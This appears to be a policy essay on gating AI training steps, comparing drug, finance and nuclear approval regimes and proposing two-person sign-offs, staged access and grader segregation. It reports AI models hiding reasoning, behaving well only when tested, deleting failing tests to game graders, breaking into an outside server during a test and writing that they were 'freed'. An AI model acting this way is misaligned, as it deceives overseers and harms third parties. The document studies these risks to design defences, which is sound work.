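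Regulators have already dealt with a product that could tell when it was being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the American cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the excess by measuring emissions as they drove the cars, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. AI developers can likewise study a model's behaviour in real work. But a gate is supposed to stop a dangerous model from being given real work at all, whereas a car can be test-driven with limited damage.

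Drug trials are a poor model for overseeing an AI that may deceive its evaluators, because a drug cannot deceive the regulator, even though its sponsor may. Financial controls assume that the person under review may know the checks and lie, as Jérôme Kerviel did at Société Générale. An accountant therefore relies on bank statements that the employee cannot alter. The uneditable transcripts that OpenAI's guidelines recommend could serve the same purpose for AI, because they stay accurate whether or not the agent thought it was in a test. But they show only what the agent did, not what it would have done if it had thought the work was real.

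Other financial controls transfer less well to AI training. Employees fear prison and losing their careers, but there is little reason to assume that a model fears anything comparable. Sending a trader on holiday interrupts a fraud because he is not there to continue it, but if one copy of a model stops work, another copy may take over the same tasks and make the same choices.

### Reading a model's reasoning

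Evaluators could more easily account for a model recognizing a test if they could see why it behaved well. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Researchers call this monitorability. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, says models are becoming harder to oversee and understand as they get more powerful.

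Measurements partly support this worry but do not establish a steady decline. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to questions they gave to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. That year, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about them. But in December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made monitoring much harder.

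Written reasoning is therefore incomplete evidence, and a developer can make it less reliable by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent. Blood tests in a drug trial don't have this weakness, because the company cannot train a patient's blood to give reassuring results. Finance has a similar problem, since an employee who knows that auditors read his emails will be careful what he writes.

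### Harm before release

The usual proposal for an "FDA for AI" would have a regulator examine a finished model before its release. But as Kierans and colleagues argue, the risks of AI begin during development. A rejected drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal a rejected model, or the company might still be using it internally as an agent.

Some harm has already occurred at that stage. In July 2026, agents working on a test for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also appeared to look for ways to hide their cheating, according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. A review before release would have come too late, because the damage occurred during the test. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* describes a milder case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model slipped unapproved instructions into notes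 on its own work during training. In one note, it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one. OpenAI called such behaviour extremely rare.

These cases count against copying the FDA's approval of sales, but less against copying its control of trials. Drug trials can also harm people before a drug goes on sale, which is why the FDA can stop a trial before the first volunteer takes a dose. The main difference is that volunteers have consented to the risk and are normally the only people harmed, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In that respect, an AI test is closer to work at a nuclear plant, where the rules also have to protect people living nearby.

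### Copies that nobody can recall

A drug manufacturer can recall a defective batch of tablets from pharmacies and from patients who have not yet taken them, but people can keep copying a model's weights after they are stolen or published. Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta could not get them back, and people soon built other models from them.

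A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 as proof that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight. Stealing a copy of a model also takes time. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes just over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft takes more than nine days, and staff have a better chance of noticing it. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025.

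Neither measure helps once a complete copy of the model is outside the developer's control. Recalling a drug batch is then a poor comparison, but other industries also deal with acts they cannot undo. Citibank needed more than two years to settle the dispute over its Revlon payment, and nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, so in both fields consent has to come before the act.

### Which nuclear comparison?

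*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors can detect uranium far more easily than a program. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but controlling their supply does little to control the weights of a trained model, and the release of those weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

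She argues that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, bring bold proposals into discussion, or show what will not work. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, apparently because the plan would have preserved America's lead. A country leading in AI could expect a similar reaction to a treaty that locked in its advantage. Her argument is a fair defence of studying the analogy, but it doesn't justify copying any particular nuclear rule.

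Hatz sorts this research into four groups, three of which concern the early history of the technology, rivalry between states, or international institutions. The usual criticisms fit those three best, because a treaty must work between governments that distrust each other and hide things, while a hold point operates inside one organisation that can read its own records. The fourth group, on domestic safety rules, is more optimistic. It includes the argument, drawn from nuclear power, that the developer should have to show that its risks stay below a limit set in advance. Setting that limit is easier than measuring whether an AI system meets it.

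### Ten years or ten months

Opponents of prior approval have a strong argument about time. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models are released and superseded within 10 to 15 months. It argues that holding back a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy, including medicine, and compares this slowdown with the deaths that critics attribute to the drug lag.

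A fixed delay takes up more of a short-lived product's useful life. If a model stays useful for a year, a 30-day review uses up about 8% of that time and a 90-day review about 25%. A ten-month FDA review takes only about 4% of a drug's 20-year patent term, although the trials before it take far more. People can keep using the previous model during the review, so they miss only the improvement, but that could be large if the new model finds a treatment for a disease.

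Most of the time and cost of approving a drug comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Researchers must wait months or years to see whether patients survive, while an AI developer can run thousands of tests on a model in a day. This difference in speed mainly concerns drug trials. A payment can pass through several checks in an afternoon, and inspectors at a nuclear plant can clear a hold point as soon as they have looked inside the pipe. Speed can still make these gates less effective, because a reviewer who must decide every few minutes may stop examining each case.

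### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI companies to convince a regulator that their products are safe before release, as drug companies must. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argued for this in more detail in *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. In an interview, *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Dunlop said that the developer should have to prove safety, because otherwise the regulator has to search for risks with much less information than the developer has. Stein accepted that the FDA's approach mainly covers risks that trials can clearly reveal, which is a serious limitation for the reasons above.

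The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, convened experts on the FDA and AI. It found that the FDA's methods best fit particular uses of AI, such as reading X-rays, because people can define the program's purpose and test whether it works. For the general models underneath, it suggested that financial regulators' approach to system-wide risk might be a better guide. That counts against using the FDA as the main guide for controlling training, which produces those general models. But the institute thought that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company most needs the regulator's consent.

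The idea briefly had support in the White House. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA's approval of drugs. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, explains that the leaked draft was far weaker. It asked companies for up to 90 days' access to new models before launch, but expressly ruled out requiring a licence. President Trump postponed the signing in May because he feared losing ground to China, and in June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) confirms that the signed order also ruled out mandatory licensing.

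The signed order was not approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because the tests were voluntary and the government had no power to reject a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still welcomed it as very much like the FDA-style checks he had urged on the Senate three years earlier (Marcus, in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*).

Opponents also argue that approval protects the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups and university laboratories cannot. This argument has some merit, since several leading AI companies now support regulation that their smaller competitors would find expensive. One answer is to exempt small developers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded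 $1 billion. Dunlop added that the cost of a large training run already keeps most companies out. But if cheaper methods let a small company build a dangerous model, that model would be exempt from approval.

*Out of Control* also argues that requiring approval for a program that generates text could be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The argument is probably weaker against a gate on an internal training run, because the run publishes nothing, but the courts have not settled the question.

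Several recent proposals for AI are based on how other industries are regulated. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Amodei's June 2026 essay used the aviation regulator as its model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold charters, as national banks do, and their executives to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers.

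Financial supervision usefully assumes that a company or its staff may hide something, but it depends on extensive inspection. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, who can draw on hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter. Nothing comparable exists for AI. AI companies would also fund the body Hassabis proposes, and the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA's dependence on company fees already gives the drug industry leverage over its regulator.

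## Which gate could fit which training step

An approval gate can block a single step inside a company, such as starting a training run or copying the weights. Many objections to an "FDA for AI" are instead about an agency that judges finished models. Drug makers, nuclear operators and banks designed their gates to guard against different kinds of failure, so each gate suits different training steps.

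| Training step | Gate that fits | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a model more users, tools or network access | Staged evidence, as in drug trials | Harm that earlier tests could not predict |
| Moving a checkpoint into internal deployment | Certification by a named person, as in batch release | A checkpoint that differs from the tested one, or a failed test that nobody followed up |
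| Starting a frontier RL run or moving weights | Consent of two people, as at a nuclear weapon | One person's mistake or malice in a quick act that is hard to undo |
| Writing graders, running training and evaluating the result | Segregation of duties, as in finance | A team that can both cause a fault and hide it |

Nobody can fully predict how a model will behave with tools it has never had, so a developer should widen the model's access in stages. The developer could let 20 researchers use a new model in a sandbox, then 200, and only then let the model work on the company's code. It would decide beforehand which results would stop it from widening access further. The number of users matters less here than the number of patients does in a drug trial, because one agent with internet access can do more damage than 200 agents without it.

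Stix and colleagues likewise recommend tiers of access to internal models, and a document on each model's abilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins. Waiting for release would be too late, because models can be in use internally before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

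Promoting a checkpoint resembles releasing a batch of medicine, because there is one file, a set of test results and a production record to compare. A named certifier can confirm that the file is the one evaluators tested and that somebody has explained every failed test. She would have less protection than a Qualified Person, since no state licenses her and her employer could replace her. The company could partly offset this by letting only its board remove her.

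Two people should consent before anyone starts a run or moves the weights, because a single command can start a run and nobody can recall stolen weights. The second person can compare the tasks, graders and network limits in the command with the approved plan, or ask why the weights need to move. Somebody still has to decide beforehand, on the evidence, whether the run is wise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators first require a risk assessment before each frontier training run and perhaps later require their own approval. He wrote that companies could carry out such runs only once or twice a year, so each one could get a long review. Frontier RL runs may be more frequent, but they are still rare compared with code changes.

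Segregation of duties matters most for graders. Suppose one team writes a grader that counts passing software tests, and the model learns to delete the tests it fails. If the same team evaluates the model by counting passing tests, the results will look excellent. An evaluator with tasks that the training team has never seen would find the fault, much as an accountant finds a missing payment by checking the bank's statement. The computer system could enforce the separation with a list of permitted combinations like Clark and Wilson's, so that nobody who edited a grader could sign the evaluation. But if copies of one model do all three jobs, they may share blind spots even when three managers supervise them.

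### Steps that suit none of them

People cannot approve each weight update, because a training run makes very many of them and people can't interpret them individually. They also cannot read every document in the training data or every edit by thousands of agents. Research ideas are even harder to control. If a model suggests a better training method and an engineer adopts it, the model has helped build its successor without any recorded event that software could block.

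For these steps, a developer has to rely on monitoring, random checks and limits on what agents can reach. It can also add hold points to a gradual process. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends a report each time a project increases its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) by a set factor. She notes that OpenAI's framework at the time called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI would run four tests, Anthropic two and Google DeepMind one.

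### An illustration: a checkpoint proposed for work on its successor

In a hypothetical example, a research team wants a new checkpoint to write training code and graders for the next model. The team's request identifies the checkpoint by a short code calculated from the weight file and lists the tasks, tools and network access the checkpoint would have. Approval would last 30 days.

| Evidence | Who prepares it |
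|---|---|
| Data, graders, alerts and departures from the plan during training | Training team, from logs it cannot edit |
| All test results, including failed and repeated tests | Evaluation team under a different executive |
| Trials in which the checkpoint had a chance to sabotage a grader | Outside assessor |
| Share of planted harmful actions that the monitor caught | Security team |

Two people must sign, and neither works on the successor or reports to anyone who does. One is a certifier who judges the checkpoint's behaviour. She compares the number of test jobs in the computing log with the number in the evaluation report, which would reveal any omitted tests. She then reads 30 randomly chosen raw transcripts and writes down her conclusion before reading any summary. If sabotage occurs in 5% of transcripts, her sample has about a 79% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.95³⁰).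 At 0.5% the chance is only 14%, so she also needs the results of an automated search of the remaining transcripts.

The other signer is a security officer who judges the containment. He recalculates the code from the weight file, tries to reach forbidden systems with the permissions in the request, and times how long a test job takes to stop when ordered. Because the two signers use different evidence, one misleading report is unlikely to fool both, but it also means that most faults have only one checker. The security officer should therefore read his own random sample for the most serious question, whether the checkpoint would sabotage its successor.

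Without both signatures, the software that allocates chips will not start any job that gives this checkpoint access to the successor's code, data or graders. Each signature applies to one weight file and one list of permissions. If engineers train the checkpoint further or give it another tool, the signatures no longer match and the jobs stop. The people who request approval cannot sign, and no AI agent has a signing key.

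If one signer refuses, the checkpoint stays out of the project. The team may bring new evidence or ask for fewer permissions, but may not look for a more agreeable signer. It can also appeal to a board committee, which hears from the signer who refused and must send its reasons to the outside assessor if it overrules her. Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, would give the board itself binding authority over training new models and widening their permissions. She also proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns, not just record them, with a representative to speak for staff who want to stay anonymous.

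If a signer doesn't answer, the training step doesn't run. After five working days, the request passes to a deputy whom the company named in advance. The delay is a nuisance, but researchers continue with the previous checkpoint in the meantime.

In an emergency, any engineer on duty can stop the checkpoint on their own, but restarting it takes both signatures. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to order a pause. Starting work on a successor has no emergency route, because a rival's new model is commercial pressure, not an emergency. If attackers were inside the company's network and only the new checkpoint could find them, a senior security officer could allow that one use for 24 hours and report it to the outside assessor within an hour. This copies the narrow exception for nuclear plants.

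Approval expires after 30 days because a checkpoint that recognised the tests and behaved well in them could still get both signatures. To renew approval, the signers would look at what the checkpoint did in real work.

### How much can people review?

Each signer in this example might need two or three days. Even at 15 minutes per approval, 400 approvals a day take 100 hours of review, which requires about 17 people reviewing for six hours each. Ten approvals a day take two and a half hours, which one person can manage in a morning.

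Six hours of review a day is optimistic. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), by Newman, Bird and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At that rate, 400 approvals a day, five days a week, would take 50 to 83 people.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company where review could not keep up. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed with AI. By April 2026 the number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about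 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Those figures imply that the number of changes nobody reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). An approval without a comment doesn't prove the reviewer skipped the work, because a good change may need no comment. But in a survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Some 47% said this had become more frequent since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 19% said it had become less frequent.

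One way to help reviewers keep up is to let AI do more of the reviewing. 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because people with the most to review were the most likely to try it. Respondents preferred remedies that moved work back to the author, such as checking a change thoroughly before asking a colleague to look at it.

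A company therefore has to choose how to divide its reviewers' time. Three reviewers working six hours a day have 1,080 minutes in total, enough to give ten decisions 108 minutes each or 400 decisions less than three minutes each. With 400 decisions, the reviewers could not properly check most of them. The log would still show 400 human approvals, which might reassure a board or a regulator more than being told that nobody had looked. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may pass without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine.

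### Software that refuses to proceed

Many software companies already use systems that block a change until a second person approves it. The main public standard for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which is meant to prevent tampering with software. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added rules for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025).

At the highest of four levels, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected version of the code. Approval covers only the final wording of the change and one destination, so an engineer needs new approval to add a line or copy the code into a different project. If a company switches off a control and lets changes through, it can claim continuous protection only from the date it restores the control. These rules would also suit graders, training settings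 and lists of agents' permissions.

The standard is weaker when AI agents write the code. It lets the person who uploads a change and the person who reviews it count as the two people. If an engineer uploads an agent's code without reading it, the reviewer may be the only person who has seen it. Newman and colleagues found that authors who could not explain their own changes had become more common. The standard also lets companies exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that installs routine updates, if no one acting alone can influence its identity or code. An AI agent fits that description badly, because one employee's instructions can change what it writes. A company that exempted its coding agents would lose most of the standard's protection.

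Anthropic called for two-party control of AI development in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), citing drug-manufacturing standards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act among its precedents. The rule would cover all systems for developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to the critical systems, so an employee would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason.

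By May 2025 Anthropic had an automated system for controlling access to model weights. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that it still had exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It also treats insiders who can request access to the weights as outside the threats this security standard must stop, although they are the people a two-person rule would most obviously restrain.

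A 2024 report on securing model weights by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, recommended keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It set out five levels of security. Belfield wrote that year that no company had reached the third, which should probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommended in 2026 that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and named RAND's fourth level. A gate on training should aim to do the same, since a chief executive may have the strongest reason to bypass it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims to make internal systems, including those for training, much more secure by July 2027.

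A signature also has to apply to the model that actually runs. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and a company could use a system like this to detect that somebody had swapped an approved checkpoint for another. The gate's settings need protection too, or an administrator could delete the rule and start the job. SLSA recommends that erasing a project's history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, and a company could require the same for any change to its list of signers.

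### Harm from many small changes

If people review only a few reserved steps, harm can build up through thousands of changes that nobody examines. Suppose agents edit a grader 200 times, and each version lets through 0.5% more bad work than the last. No single edit would worry a reviewer, but the final grader passes 2.7 times as much bad work as the original (1.005²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7). Because the model learns from this grader, the fault has affected its training throughout by the time the model reaches a gate.

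The company that He and colleagues studied shows why such harm could go unnoticed. As human review declined, the share of changes that engineers had to reverse stayed flat, so there was no sudden fall in quality. But that measure misses many defects, as well as code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain, and the researchers warn that these problems could accumulate unobserved.

To review the accumulated change, a reviewer at each gate can compare the current grader with the version that passed the previous gate, rather than with last week's version. Suppose she runs both on the same 1,000 stored attempts, and the old grader passes 40 bad ones while the new one passes 108. The drift is then obvious. Using the older version as the baseline guards against the kind of drift that Vaughan described at NASA. The comparison works only for faults that the stored attempts contain, and only if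 the agents cannot edit those attempts.

Random checks can find other faults. If 100 of 100,000 changes are harmful, a company that reviews 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of examining at least one harmful change (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Finding one would justify searching for the rest. However, reviewing the sample takes 250 hours at 15 minutes per change, and a reviewer may miss a change that is harmful only in combination with others.

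The company can also limit what unreviewed changes can affect. It could require two people for any edit to graders, monitors, evaluation code or agents' permissions, and exempt ordinary research code. Anthropic already requires extra reviews for some changes to code for its weights and security systems, and uses Claude to help review routine changes. But an agent may influence a grader through a file that nobody thought to protect, so the company should also keep every approved version and be able to rebuild from the last sound one. Rebuilding repairs the damage only if the flawed model has not already acted outside the company.

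These replies only partly solve the problem, and people who stop reading small changes may also become worse at judging large ones. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he was reluctant to hand code review over to an agent because it was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product. The survey was inconclusive on this point, with 43% of respondents saying review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code and 38% disagreeing. If the worry is justified, random checks are also useful for keeping the people who sign at the important gates familiar with the work.
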